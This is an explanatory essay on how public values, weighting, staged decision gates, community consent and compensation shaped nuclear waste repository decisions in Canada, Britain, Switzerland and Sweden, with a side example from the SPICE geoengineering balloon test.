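Under the method's rules, an objective should be something the options differ on, so the team left out compliance with the law, which every option would need. It should be an end, such as a secure facility, rather than a means, such as collaborative decision-making. It should not overlap with another objective, because the same concern would then count twice. Having more of it should be either always better or always worse.

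Under these rules, the ten questions became eight objectives: public health and safety, worker health and safety, community well-being, security, fairness, adaptability, economic viability and environmental integrity. Some of the public's concerns changed a good deal in the process.

| Question published in 2003 | What the team did with it in 2004 |
|---|---|
| Human health, safety and well-being | Split it into public health and safety, worker health and safety, and community well-being |
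| Security; environmental integrity; economic viability | Kept each as an objective |
| Institutions and governance | Applied it partly to the whole assessment and partly as a factor in adaptability |
| Engagement and participation | Treated it as an influence on fairness, community well-being and adaptability |
| Aboriginal values; ethical considerations | Applied them to the whole assessment, with no score of their own |

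Splitting the health question was an improvement, because an option can be good for the public and dangerous for the miners who build it. The team gave Aboriginal values no score, reasoning that they were relevant to everything. That decision is harder to defend, because nobody can tell from the result how much those values counted.

The team went back over what people had told the NWMO and drew up a list of seven Canadian values. One was "flexibility and adaptability", although none of the ten questions had mentioned adaptability by name. Several of the values conflicted. People thought that the generation that had used the electricity should deal with the waste, but they also wanted to leave later generations free to decide. Some wanted the waste far from cities, while others wanted to move it as little as possible. The weights are supposed to settle conflicts like these, which a list of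 values cannot do.

### Who chose the numbers

Each of the nine team members scored the three methods on all eight objectives. They considered the next 175 years separately from the period after that, up to 10,000 years. The shorter period roughly matches the seven generations over which Aboriginal peoples in Canada traditionally judge the consequences of a decision. On average, the deep repository scored highest on nearly every objective, and central storage scored higher than storage at the reactors. The ranges of individual scores overlapped somewhat. The repository's lead grew when the team imagined pessimistic futures and shrank when it imagined optimistic ones.

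This pattern makes sense because a storage facility needs guards, repairs and money for as long as the waste is dangerous, and the designers expected to rebuild or replace the buildings about every 300 years. This upkeep would be only an inconvenience if Canada stayed rich and well governed for ten thousand years, but otherwise a sealed repository is a much better place for the waste.

The team of nine specialists set the weights as well as the scores, calling the weights illustrative and testing some alternatives. The citizens' dialogue was running at the same time, and its final report came out after the team had finished, so the team could use only early findings. The public helped decide what to measure but did not set any of the scores or weights.

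In this case, using the public's weights might not have changed the ranking much. An option that scores best on nearly every objective will rank first under almost any weights, except for people who care a great deal about an objective where it doesn't lead. The scores affected the ranking more than the weights could have, and the public had the least involvement in scoring.

The NWMO then asked Canadians to comment on the comparison method and on the strengths and limits of each option. In *Comments by J.A.L. Robertson on "Assessing the Options"*, Robertson found serious problems in both the method and the team's use of it. The NWMO also planned a one-day workshop for September 2005, where other people would score and weight the three options themselves. In its slides, NWMO (2005) acknowledged that it would be hard to repeat the team's several months of work in a day. A second set of scores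 was a good idea, but the NWMO had already published its draft recommendation in May.

### The fourth option

That draft, the NWMO's *Choosing a Way Forward* (2005), recommended none of the three methods as they stood. The NWMO expected both kinds of storage to work well for at least 175 years, but thought it imprudent to rely on strong institutions for thousands of years after that. Deep disposal did not depend on institutions in the long run, but it was hard to adapt, and citizens had said they valued adaptability. The NWMO therefore proposed a fourth approach, Adaptive Phased Management, which ends with deep disposal but gets there slowly.

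For roughly the first thirty years, the fuel stays at the reactors while the NWMO finds a willing host community and builds an underground laboratory at the site. It also decides whether to dig shallow caverns there, about 50 metres down, for interim storage. Over the next thirty years, researchers use the laboratory to test the rock and the technology, and the NWMO decides, with public involvement, when to build the repository. Filling it takes another thirty years or so. People then monitor the waste and keep the tunnels accessible until a later generation feels confident enough to close them, perhaps 300 years after the start.

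The NWMO estimated the cost at about 24 billion Canadian dollars in 2002 prices, or 22 billion without the shallow caverns. The estimate includes developing the technology to retrieve fuel from the repository, but not the retrieval itself. Later generations could therefore retrieve the waste, but would have to pay for it themselves.

The federal government accepted the recommendation in 2007. In January 2026 its assessment agency and the nuclear regulator announced that they were working on a joint assessment of the repository project, according to Northwatch's *Comments on the Nuclear Waste Management Organization's Initial Project Description* (2026). Seaborn's panel had thought in 1998 that it would take about two years to settle on a method that the public accepted, but it took nine.

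### How weights change the answer

An invented example with only two criteria shows why a phased option can do so well. In it, specialists score three options out of 100 for long-term safety and for adaptability. The last three columns show each option's total when safety has 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the weight and adaptability has the rest.

| Invented scores | Safety | Adaptability | Total, safety 10% | Total, safety 50% | Total, safety 90% |
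|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposal | 90 | 30 | 36 | 60 | 84 |
| Storage at reactors | 40 | 80 | 76 | 60 | 44 |
| Phased disposal | 80 | 70 | 71 | 75 | 79 |

If *w* is safety's share of the weight, disposal scores 90*w* + 30(1 − *w*), which simplifies to 30 + 60*w*. Storage scores 80 − 40*w*, and phased disposal scores 70 + 10*w*. Phased disposal scores higher than storage when *w* is above 0.2 and higher than disposal when *w* is below 0.8, so it ranks first when safety carries between 20 and 80 per cent of the weight.

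The phased option lets people support the same plan even if they disagree strongly about whether safety matters more than adaptability. Without it, disposal and storage would tie at 50 per cent, and the public would have to argue about that question. Adding a good option helped more here than refining the weights could have, which is a reason to let participants suggest options as well as judge them.

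The result depends on the specialists' scores, though. A sceptic might say that tunnels left open for centuries are dangerous because a war or a flood could come before anyone seals them. If the specialists lowered phased disposal's safety score from 80 to 60, it would win only when safety has between about 33 and 57 per cent of the weight, a range less than half as wide as before.

It is also easy to ask people about weights in the wrong way. If a survey asks how important safety is, nearly everyone will say that it is very important. But as Ben-Eli and colleagues explain, a high weight on safety means accepting a fairly large loss on other objectives for a fairly small gain in safety. In the example, people choosing between storage and disposal need to answer a harder but much more useful question, which is whether raising safety from 40 to 90 is worth a fall in adaptability from 80 to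 30.

Double counting can change the result without anyone noticing. Suppose the organisers add a third criterion, "ease of retrieval", on which every option gets the same score as it does on adaptability, and weight all three equally. Although nobody has changed their mind, safety now has a third of the weight instead of half, and storage, which used to tie with disposal, beats it by 67 to 50.

Finally, weighted scores let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. That is reasonable if a safety score of 40 means "safe, but with less margin". If it means "likely to poison the groundwater", no amount of adaptability should make up for it. The usual solution is to set a minimum level of safety and compare only the options that meet it.

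### Britain's committee

Britain, which had also tried to go straight to burial, went through a similar process at about the same time. A lay panel quoted in Nuclear Engineering International pointed out that Nirex, the industry's waste company, had spent £450 million on deep disposal and then failed to get permission for further research. In 2003 the government appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management and asked it to start again from the full range of options.

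The committee began with about fifteen methods, including firing the waste into space and putting it under an ice sheet. It cut these to a short list of mainly long-term storage, deep disposal and phased deep disposal. Specialists then scored the options against criteria, which the committee's members weighted after hearing from the public through citizens' panels and other events. The members also discussed the options as a whole, without numbers, to check the scoring. In 2006 they recommended deep disposal, with secure storage until a repository was ready.

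The division of labour was therefore clearer than in Canada, where the same nine people did both the scoring and weighting. In both countries, however, the public's views influenced the weights only through an appointed group. The British committee also had phased disposal on its short list from the start, but most of its members came to view it less favourably than the NWMO did. They thought the benefits of leaving a repository open for centuries after filling it didn't justify the added risk. Although the two countries used similar methods and consulted widely, they disagreed about how long to keep the tunnels open. Scoring helps show the source of such a disagreement, but it doesn't produce a single correct answer.

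### Did the dialogue change Canada's plan?

Both countries chose deep disposal, which their nuclear industries had wanted all along. *Strategic Action in Nuclear Waste Disposal* (Durant, 2006) argues that Canada's NWMO used humble language and public dialogue to carry through a technical choice that the industry had made years before. Durant calls this "strategic adaptation", a term from a study of Sweden's waste company, which had responded to outside demands without opening the core of its technology to discussion.

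The tone changed. Durant quotes an industry spokesman who had once attributed opposition to nuclear power to a "bison mentality", whereas NWMO's *Understanding the Choices* (2004) refers to "the inherent wisdom of citizens". But changing tone is easy, so the plan itself is better evidence.

AECL's original concept had no provision for monitoring or retrieval, and the 2005 plan had both. Durant accepts that these were real public demands, as was the demand to proceed in steps. But people had already asked for monitoring and retrieval at the 1996–97 hearings, so the 2004 dialogue probably didn't lead to their inclusion. Nor did the fourth option introduce them, since by 2005 the ordinary disposal option already included extended monitoring and the technology for retrieval, as NWMO acknowledges. Public pressure may well have been the cause, but if so, it came from the hearings, where the public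 had been angry and the proposal had failed.

The decision points also have mixed origins. The US National Research Council's *Disposition of High-Level Waste and Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2001) recommended a stepwise process within a flexible and adaptive management system a year before the NWMO existed. An international expert consensus was moving in the same direction as Canadian opinion, so it's hard to separate their influence. Even without a dialogue, the NWMO might have proposed a repository built in stages.

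One smaller change is easier to attribute to public input. The law specified disposal in the Canadian Shield. Dowdeswell reports that some people who answered the ten questions asked the NWMO to look at other kinds of rock. The final plan allowed a repository in sedimentary rock as well. This also suited the NWMO, because it made far more of the country available for a site.

Durant also claims that the emphasis on adaptability was a late shift. He says the NWMO's second discussion document, in 2004, left monitoring and retrieval out of every option and played down adaptability because permanent disposal would leave little need for it. This is the weakest part of his case, because the NWMO's own Assessment Team had made adaptability one of its eight objectives that June and had called for any chosen method to proceed in flexible stages. The NWMO may have been slow to take up the idea, but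 it didn't invent it at the last minute to win people over.

His complaint about who framed the question is stronger. The waste owners controlled the NWMO, although the Seaborn panel had wanted an independent agency. The future of nuclear power stayed outside the study, as it had in the 1990s. This affects even the apparently technical question of how much waste to plan for. The NWMO planned for 3.7 million fuel bundles, assuming that the existing reactors would run for an average of 40 years each. New reactors would produce more. Some people would accept a repository for existing waste but oppose one that makes it easier to produce more. The study gave them no way to express this view that could affect the result.

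If deep disposal really is the best method, an honest comparison would also have led to it, so the NWMO's choice does not show that the dialogue was a sham. It also does not matter much whether the NWMO adopted the public's conditions out of conviction or because it needed public support, since the repository would stay open to inspection either way. Nobody knows what the NWMO would have done if most of the 462 citizens had insisted on keeping the waste at the surface. On the available evidence, public values probably had much more effect on how Canada would bury its waste and when it would seal the repository than on whether it would bury the waste.

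### Can lay people judge safety itself?

In Canada and Britain, the public supplied values and specialists scored the options for safety, although the NWMO itself said that whether something is safe enough is for society to decide. Assessing safety involves choosing which accidents to consider and how much doubt to accept, and neither choice is purely scientific. Switzerland is a good test because it let lay people look at the safety assessments directly.

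Emmenegger followed the Safety Panel in Zurich North-East, one of the regions that Nagra, the waste producers' co-operative, was considering for the Swiss repository. The panel started in 2011 with fourteen members and little expertise. Its job was to examine safety for the regional conference and say whether the experts' reports were understandable.

The members began by asking how dangerous the waste is. Experts usually answer such questions by multiplying the damage an accident would do by its probability. The panel found this unsatisfying, because the probability was hard to estimate and the damage could be severe. They compared the waste to a tiger in a cage, and wanted to know about the tiger when most experts talked about the cage. So they asked the official forum of experts what would happen if a surface facility suddenly lost all its walls, containers and shielding. At a meeting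 in 2014, a member of the conference accused them of conjuring up hell.

The panel knew the scenario was unrealistic. Bare nuclear fuel is frightening anywhere, so imagining it cannot show which design is more likely to fail. The scenario is more useful when the consequences depend on the place. One of the proposed surface sites was in an area with groundwater that the region might need for drinking. Most of the panel wanted to rule that site out while the position of the groundwater was uncertain, and they could decide this without calculating the odds of an accident.

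#### The landfill at Kölliken

In the spring of 2014 the panel visited a hazardous-waste landfill at Kölliken, where workers were still cleaning up the site. The authorities had let the landfill open in 1978, relying on expert feasibility studies and ignoring residents' objections. It closed in 1985, after the signs of failure became impossible to ignore. The panel concluded that the main causes of the failure were institutional rather than technical, because the operators had supervised themselves.

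They developed this into what they called "process safety". In a 2015 report they proposed four things to check alongside the official geological criteria: whether the process has checks and balances, whether it is transparent, whether it plans for the long term, and how it handles scientific evidence. They wanted to know what would make the authorities stop if the risks became unacceptable. Lay people are well placed to ask this, because they don't need training in geology to notice that a company is inspecting itself. Emmenegger reports that Flüeler, speaking as the canton's expert, later called process safety one of the main contributions of the Swiss search.

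The panel also examined the technical case, commenting on each of the regulator's thirteen safety criteria when Nagra compared the possible sites. The members did not dispute the calculated radiation doses, which were far below the legal limit at every site, but they suggested modelling several unfavourable assumptions together, such as faster erosion combined with water moving more easily through the rock. They later asked the experts to explain what the models assumed and how much those assumptions affected the results. These were sensible requests, and the panel could make them without doing the modelling itself.

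#### Safety at 22 per cent

The Safety Panel's sharpest conflict was about weighting. A separate lay panel comparing sites for the surface buildings had at first used exclusion criteria, which rule a site out completely, but then adopted a planning tool that weighed interests against each other. In this tool, "technology/logistics/safety" was a single category with 22 per cent of the weight, so safety alone counted for even less. The Safety Panel objected that if safety came first, as everyone in the process said it did, it should override everything else. The regional conference sided with the planners and approved the tool.

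Both panels had a point. If safety has all the weight, a tiny improvement in safety justifies any amount of damage to farmland or villages, which almost nobody believes. But if safety is only part of a category worth 22 per cent, a site over drinking water can win because it has good road access. A fixed minimum avoids both problems. In 2020 the conference reopened the choice of sites because Nagra's research had made it clearer where the groundwater was. The surface panel then returned to something similar to a fixed minimum by bringing back its exclusion criteria and putting the protection of drinking water first. The Safety Panel strongly supported a new site away from the groundwater, though it disliked the shorter distance to people's homes. It also proposed moving the plant that repackages the waste out of the region, which others wanted too, and Nagra adopted the idea.

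The panel had much less effect on where the repository itself would go. When Nagra chose a different region in 2022, the members said they could not tell whether the decision was well founded, because Nagra had not yet released the technical documents behind it. The panel and its regional conference were then about to close. Emmenegger concludes that Swiss debates about safety have mostly reinforced the divide between experts and citizens, partly because most people there trust the experts.

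This case may not generalise. The panel was not a random sample, opponents of nuclear power were prominent in it, and it had about eleven years, whereas most mini-publics have a few days. Emmenegger shows that the panel's members learned to understand and question the safety case, but he did not set out to measure whether their questions made any site safer.

A shorter process can also help lay people understand the issues, though they may still support a technology that specialists doubt. The fifteen-member lay panel quoted by Nuclear Engineering International impressed the magazine with its understanding after a single conference. The panel called for intensive research into transmutation, which changes long-lived waste into less dangerous material, despite the doubts of one of its expert witnesses. The NWMO later judged that transmutation was unlikely to be practical or economic in Canada.

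Lay people can judge a good deal about safety, including which accidents matter to them, whether the explanations make sense and who oversees the operator. They have no good way to check a calculation of radiation doses over the next million years. For that they need experts who don't work for the developer. The Swiss safety panels had a budget to invite their own experts.

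## Dividing the decision into stages, with consent and a right to withdraw

The lay safety panel in Zurich North-East wanted to know what would make the authorities stop if the risks became unacceptable. In a staged process, the next decision point should halt the project in that case. But a plan can easily include decision points at which nobody could actually stop the project, and a community's formal right to refuse sometimes expires before the community knows what it is agreeing to.

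### How a gate works

A working gate establishes in advance what is being decided, who decides it, what evidence they need, and what they can undo afterwards. Suppose a waste agency wants to drill deep boreholes near a village. At this gate, the council and the safety regulator decide only whether to allow the drilling, using surface surveys and what geologists already know about the area. If the results are bad, the agency seals the boreholes and leaves. A later decision to dig a shaft would need much stronger evidence, because the shaft costs far more and damages the rock that is supposed to contain the waste.

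In *One Step at a Time* (2003), the US National Research Council distinguished two ways of dividing a repository project into stages. In linear staging, the agency plans every stage at the start and judges itself by whether it keeps to the schedule and budget, so going back counts as failure. In adaptive staging, which the council recommended, the agency stops after each stage, reviews what it has learned, and decides what to do next, with going back as one of the options. The two can look identical on paper, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to ask the agency what it will do if the next review finds against going ahead.

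Going back can mean reversing a decision or physically retrieving the waste. A reversal requires someone with the power to order it, money to pay for it, and somewhere to put the waste. The Netherlands has adopted reversibility as a guiding principle but has no mechanism for carrying it out, according to Dekker and van Est. Countries also disagree about how long waste should remain retrievable. Flüeler reports that Germany wants it to be recoverable for 500 years, while Switzerland plans for retrieval only as long as a pilot facility stays open.

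Emmenegger describes the Swiss search as "sequential opening and closing", a phrase from other researchers. At each stage the debate opens, residents and organisations comment, formal hearings follow, and then the debate partly closes. The first stage produced six possible regions, the second left three, and the third left one. Partly closing the debate lets people in rejected regions stop worrying, and people in the remaining regions don't have to argue about everything again. But when a region dropped out, the authorities dissolved its regional conference, so if the chosen site ever fails, they may have to go back to places where nobody has followed the subject for years.

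### A gate for a balloon

One of the clearest examples of a gate comes from SPICE, a much smaller British project that studied whether particles in the stratosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In 2011 its engineers wanted to fly a tethered balloon a kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. The water was harmless, but the test would have been a visible step towards a technology that alarms many people. The research council funding most of the work therefore refused to allow the test until an independent panel had reviewed it.

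*Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) describes the review. Macnaghten chaired the panel, so this is partly an insider's account. The panel used five criteria. Two were conventional requirements that the test be safe and comply with regulations. The team also had to explain its purpose clearly, describe the technology's possible later uses and their effects, and have a way of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought of it.

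The panel met in June 2011. It was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria, and the funder postponed the test that September. The team cancelled the test in May 2012 but continued the laboratory and computer work. The project's leader attributed the cancellation to the lack of rules for geoengineering experiments and a patent application that people connected with the project had filed on similar technology.

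The gate was only one reason the balloon test was stopped. Campaigners were pressing ministers to cancel it, and the patent, which was not among the panel's criteria, gave the team a separate reason to give up. But the delay allowed these problems to come out before the launch. The panel was also right to consider more than the test itself. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols* (Pidgeon and colleagues, 2013) found that most participants in public workshops on SPICE would let the test go ahead, although very few were comfortable with using the technology. If the panel had considered only whether a balloon and some water were acceptable, it would probably have approved the test.

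Stopping was easy in this case because the funder controlled the money and had not yet spent much of it on the test. It is much harder for a waste agency to stop after working on one valley for thirty years, and for a council to tell it to leave.

### Four ways of giving communities power

Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and Canada have all tried to find a repository site with some form of local agreement. They gave the power to refuse to different bodies and let it expire at different times.

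| | Who can refuse | Until when | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | The municipal council | The government's decision on a permit | Construction began in 2025 |
| Switzerland | The canton, before the 2003 nuclear law; now only voters nationally | A possible referendum on the general licence | Licence application in 2024 |
| Britain, since 2018 | Local councils, then residents | A test of public support, after drilling | Still looking for a site |
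| Canada | The host municipality and host First Nation | A signed hosting agreement | Site chosen in 2024 |

#### Sweden

In Sweden, the government normally needs the municipal council's agreement before it can permit a nuclear waste repository. SKB, the nuclear industry's waste company, wrote to every municipality in 1992 to find places willing to host a feasibility study. Storuman and Malå, both in the thinly populated north, took part. SKB left both places after voters rejected further work in local referendums, by about 71 per cent in Storuman in 1995 and about 54 per cent in Malå in 1997.

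Neither council had to use its legal veto, which applies only when the government is about to grant a permit, many years later. But a company that will eventually need a council's agreement has little reason to spend a decade in a place that has already refused, so the veto protected residents long before the councils could use it.

SKB then concentrated on municipalities with nuclear plants and their neighbours, and in 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. The safety regulator supported the application. An environmental court asked for better evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion, and SKB tried to supply it. Östhammar's council then voted in favour of the repository in October 2020, and the government approved it in January 2022.

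The Swedish government can override a municipality's veto for a repository of exceptional national importance if it can't find a suitable site elsewhere. It hasn't needed to. The people of Östhammar had lived beside reactors for decades, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a municipality without a nuclear industry would vote.

#### Switzerland

Dividing a decision into smaller steps doesn't reassure people who believe that the first step will settle the rest. In 1995, voters in Nidwalden, the small Swiss canton that contains Wellenberg, narrowly refused a repository there. The developers concluded that they had asked for too much at once, so in 2002 they asked only for permission to dig an exploratory tunnel. The voters refused again, by a larger margin. Switzerland later removed the cantonal veto.

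The nuclear law of 2003 abolished the cantonal veto and moved the decision to the national level, where voters can demand a referendum. Emmenegger explains that the government created the regional conferences partly to make up for the loss of the veto. Each conference has about 100 members, including people from local organisations and German municipalities across the border. Members can question, comment and negotiate, but they have no veto. Some researchers have asked what participation means for people who can talk but not decide, though others have found the process relatively free of conflict.

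A national referendum is a poor substitute for a local veto. Residents of Northern Lägern would make up a tiny share of the voters, and everyone else would have a good reason to approve a site that isn't near them. The old rule was also seriously flawed because it let a canton of about 40,000 people block a project meant to serve the whole country. Switzerland has made steady progress without a local veto, and Sweden has made more with one, so the veto can't determine whether a country gets a repository.

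#### Britain

In 2008 the British government invited communities to volunteer to host a repository for radioactive waste. The district councils of Copeland and Allerdale, in west Cumbria, came forward, as did Cumbria County Council. Copeland contains Sellafield, where Britain stores most of its high-level waste. On 30 January 2013, after about three years of preparation, Copeland's executive voted six to one to continue and Allerdale's voted five to two, but the county's cabinet voted seven to three against. The government had promised to go ahead only if both the district and the county agreed, so the search in west Cumbria ended.

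The county's leaders doubted the geology and worried about the Lake District's reputation. They also pointed out that the right to withdraw was not written into law. The government could therefore take it back later, so it would not reassure a council that distrusted the government.

Under the policy that replaced this one for England in 2018, a community partnership meets for years while Nuclear Waste Services, the developer, studies the area. The partnership can spend up to £1 million a year on local projects, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling begins. Only after the drilling do residents take part in a test of public support, which might be a referendum. Councils can withdraw at any time before that test. Residents would therefore know a good deal about the local geology before committing themselves.

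Communities have used the right to withdraw. In February 2024 the council responsible for South Holderness, in Yorkshire, withdrew within a month of the announcement that the area was being considered. Lincolnshire's county council withdrew in June 2025, after the developer, Nuclear Waste Services, had shifted its focus from an old gas terminal to farmland. The developer had already dropped Allerdale because there was too little suitable rock. By mid-2025 only two areas remained, both in Copeland. A single new council has replaced the county and district councils there, so they can no longer vote differently from each other, as they did in 2013.

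A right to withdraw makes planning difficult, since one local election can end several years of work. But a repository takes more than a century to fill and close, and a community that stayed only because the deadline to withdraw had passed would be a bad place to build one.

#### Canada

The NWMO, which runs Canada's programme of phased disposal, began its search for a repository site in 2010, and 22 communities expressed interest. Any community could withdraw until it signed a final agreement. By 2024 two areas remained, both in Ontario. The municipality of South Bruce voted in favour of hosting the repository by 51.2 per cent to 48.8, a majority of 78 votes. In Ignace, a township of about 1,200 people, 640 people took part in a poll and 77 per cent supported hosting it.

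The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose community is closer to the Ignace site than the township is, also voted yes that November. It does not seem to have published a vote count. The Nation said at the time that the vote meant it was willing to go on to detailed assessment, not that it had approved the repository. Ten days later the NWMO chose the site. *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (World Nuclear News, 2026) describes the choice as the result of a 14-year consent-based process.

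Ignace agreed about eighteen months before the federal assessment began, whereas Östhammar agreed after the regulator had finished its main review. Asking for consent early avoids studying a site whose residents don't want it, but residents can't be fully informed at that stage. A sponsor that wants to avoid unwanted studies and also obtain informed consent has to ask before the assessment and again once the findings are available. According to We the Nuclear Free North, a coalition that campaigns against the project, the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation arranged a second decision for itself by announcing its own regulatory assessment and approval process (*Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository*, 2026).

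Flüeler is sceptical of searches that put volunteers first. He calls this a "social fix" and compares it to the older habit of treating waste as a purely technical problem. A willing community may have unsuitable rock, as Allerdale did. He also thinks a site needs consent, meaning that few or no people object, rather than consensus, where everyone actively agrees. South Bruce would have been a weak choice even by that lower standard.

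### Can a government speed up and keep its gates?

Canada's host communities agreed to a process that still had several approval stages ahead, including a federal impact assessment and licensing by the nuclear regulator. The assessment's planning phase opened on 5 January 2026, and the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada gave people until 4 February to comment on a summary of the project (*Public notice*, 2026). Alexandre Boulerice, an opposition MP, complained that people had no time to properly read the full description, which was over 1,200 pages long (*NDP urges government to listen to the public & extend consultation period*, 2026). The NWMO now plans to bury about 5.9 million fuel bundles, up from the 3.7 million it assumed in 2005.

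In March the agency sent the project to an independent review panel, as Canadian law requires for nuclear projects of this kind, according to its notice in *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project* (2026). In April it asked for comments on what the NWMO would have to study and how the public would take part, and held meetings in several towns. *Comments invited and information sessions* (2026) lists nine places where people could read the documents on paper. The formal assessment began on 3 July.

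Nine days earlier, the government had said it might take a faster route by listing the repository as a project of national interest under the Building Canada Act of 2025. The Minister of One Canadian Economy's *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act* (2026) explains that listing would move the regulatory question from "whether" a project should proceed to "how". According to the law firm MLT Aikins (2026), in *Cold Lake First Nation Challenges The Pacific Link Pipeline*, the government treats the first listed project, an oil pipeline, as approved, and the rest of the process deals only with the conditions for building and running it.

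There are reasonable arguments for this. The waste already exists, the hosts have agreed, and having two federal bodies review the same project can waste a lot of time. The government also has to consult Indigenous peoples before listing anything, and it has called their support critical. If it lists the repository, officials would still write technical conditions to limit the repository's effects.

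But the hosts' consent cannot replace the safety review, because Ignace's residents had no way to judge whether the rock would hold the waste. NetNewsLedger's *NWMO cites ancient groundwater at Revell site as regulators continue review* (2026) reports that in early November 2026 the NWMO said very old groundwater at the site supported its safety case, though it had taken only limited samples. If the government lists the project now, it will decide whether to build while the evidence is still coming in. If the review later finds a serious flaw, somebody will have to reverse an approval, which is politically much harder than withholding one.

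In the same announcement, the government made the listing of two northern transport projects conditional on completing assessments under Indigenous treaties. It stated no such condition for the repository. The first of the two projects, the Mackenzie Valley Highway, has since been listed.

Opponents are more pessimistic, and Brennain Lloyd of the environmental group Northwatch, quoted by We the Nuclear Free North, thinks the full impact assessment would very likely stop if the project were listed. This is a campaigner's prediction, but it has some basis. The coalition points out that the government had already proposed letting the nuclear regulator vet nuclear projects still in the planning phase of an impact assessment, and the repository was in that phase in June. Lloyd also told CBC that any assessment of long-term safety would be lost because the official notice describes a 160-year project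 (Law, 2026, *Canada issues notice about nuclear waste repository as possible national interest project*). This second worry is less convincing on its own, because the 160-year figure had already appeared in January as the operating period, during the ordinary assessment, and it doesn't rule out studying what happens afterwards.

Bill C-39, introduced in September 2026, would change the decision stages for nuclear projects more generally. Lewandowski (2026), in *Grands projets : ce que C-39 changerait pour les promoteurs*, reports that it would make the nuclear regulator responsible for their impact assessments. The government could also publish information about a national-interest project up to 30 days after authorising it, instead of 30 days before, which would be too late for people to use the information to influence the decision. The bill was in committee in November 2026.

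The government had not decided whether to list the repository when the American Nuclear Society reported on it on 21 October, five days before comments closed. If the government wanted to keep its original promise, it could wait for the review panel before deciding whether to proceed, and still remove some of the delay by combining permits and setting deadlines for officials.

### Paying communities to agree

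In May 2026 Ignace announced that it had received C$10 million under its hosting agreement, and members of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had received payments the year before, according to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), a repost of the American Nuclear Society's report. Compensation seems fair, since the hosts take on a burden for everyone else, but it is less obvious whether it persuades people.

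The best-known evidence comes from Wolfenschiessen, the municipality in Nidwalden where Nagra's Wellenberg project would have been built. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), Frey and Oberholzer-Gee report a 1993 survey of 305 residents, of whom 50.8 per cent said they would accept the repository. Interviewers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament also paid every resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, depending on the version of the question. Support fell to 24.6 per cent, and it was no higher for larger sums than for smaller ones. When interviewers raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

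Frey and Oberholzer-Gee think people had been willing to accept the waste out of a sense of duty, and that payment turned a civic question into a commercial one. They also tested whether residents took the money as a sign of danger, and found little support for this. But people were asked in one interview whether they would accept the waste, first without payment and then with it, and some may have felt that saying yes the second time would make them look as if they could be bought.

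Wolfenschiessen accepted the repository in a real vote in 1994, when the plan by then included payments to the municipality. The survey result is therefore a poor guide to how people vote on an actual offer. South Korea is an even stronger counterexample. In 2005, four municipalities competed for a repository for less dangerous waste and the grant of 300 billion won that came with it. All four voted in favour, and Gyeongju won with 89.5 per cent support.

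The form of payment probably explains some of the difference. The Swiss survey offered cash to individuals, while Gyeongju's grant went to the city. Mansfield, Van Houtven and Huber (2002), in *Compensating for Public Harms*, found that people tended to prefer public goods to cash as compensation. A new clinic helps the whole town and doesn't feel like a bribe to individual residents. The Korean waste was also less hazardous, and the law promised that the winning area would not have to take facilities for spent fuel. Many local people thought the later expansion of the spent-fuel store at Gyeongju's reactors broke that promise.

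Sweden separated payment from consent when it chose a site for its nuclear waste repository. In 2009, before SKB announced its choice between Östhammar and Oskarshamn, the industry agreed to invest up to 2 billion kronor in the two municipalities, with three quarters going to the one that did not get the repository. Oskarshamn was not chosen and received the larger share, so it was hard to call the money a bribe to host the waste. The arrangement worked partly because both places wanted the repository. Elsewhere, a sponsor would do better to settle safety and the right to refuse before it mentions money, and to pay for a community's lawyers and independent experts whether or not the community agrees.

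### Who counts as affected

A sponsor that offers a veto has to decide who holds it. The Canadian site is 21 kilometres from the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation and 43 kilometres from Ignace. The city of Dryden lies about 20 kilometres beyond the Nation in the other direction, roughly as far from the site as Ignace. People from the surrounding towns use Dryden's public services. Dryden is not a host and has no hosting agreement, even though the NWMO's own studies predict that the repository will have significant social and economic effects there.

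In October 2026 Dryden's council voted to ask the government not to list the project, but did not say that it opposed the repository itself. Dryden would have to provide services for the new workers, although the NWMO might see the request as a bid for money, and perhaps it partly is.

First Nations outside the host community have challenged the project more fundamentally. In October 2024, the chiefs of Grand Council Treaty #3, which represents First Nations across the treaty territory that includes the site, unanimously passed a resolution against the project, according to We the Nuclear Free North. After the NWMO chose the site, Eagle Lake First Nation went to court, arguing that the land was also part of its traditional territory and that the NWMO had wrongly refused to treat the nation as a host. The Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation has its own right to decide, and nobody outside it can settle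 whether the nearest nation may consent to a project that others sharing the territory reject.

A recent ruling suggests that the excluded nations can't rely on the nuclear regulator for a veto. Kebaowek First Nation had challenged the approval of a different facility, one for low-level waste at Chalk River, citing the UN declaration on Indigenous rights, which calls for free, prior and informed consent. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal decided that the regulator did not have to apply the declaration when judging whether consultation had been adequate (Torys, *Kebaowek*, 2026). The government is responsible for aligning federal law with the declaration. The duty to consult remains, and the Supreme Court expects to hear a related case in 2027.

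Switzerland drew wider boundaries. The Federal Office of Energy mapped the area that each site might affect, which brought 39 municipalities into the regional conference for Zurich North-East. But none of them could refuse the repository. It is harder for a sponsor to let each group stop the project when it includes more people.

People nearest a site are often more willing to accept it than those slightly further away. Wolfenschiessen and Copeland were both in favour, but Wolfenschiessen's canton and Copeland's county, Cumbria, were against. The nearest community usually gets most of the jobs and money, and it may already depend on a nuclear plant, while its neighbours get the traffic and a bad reputation. A sponsor looking for agreement therefore has a reason to draw a tight boundary around the area whose consent it seeks.

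For SPICE, a boundary based on the balloon's physical risks would have included only the airfield and perhaps a few Norfolk villages, while one based on the technology's purpose would have included everyone on Earth. Nobody could have organised a vote on that scale. The panel's criteria dealt with this by requiring the researchers to find out about wider views, without giving anyone outside the project a veto.

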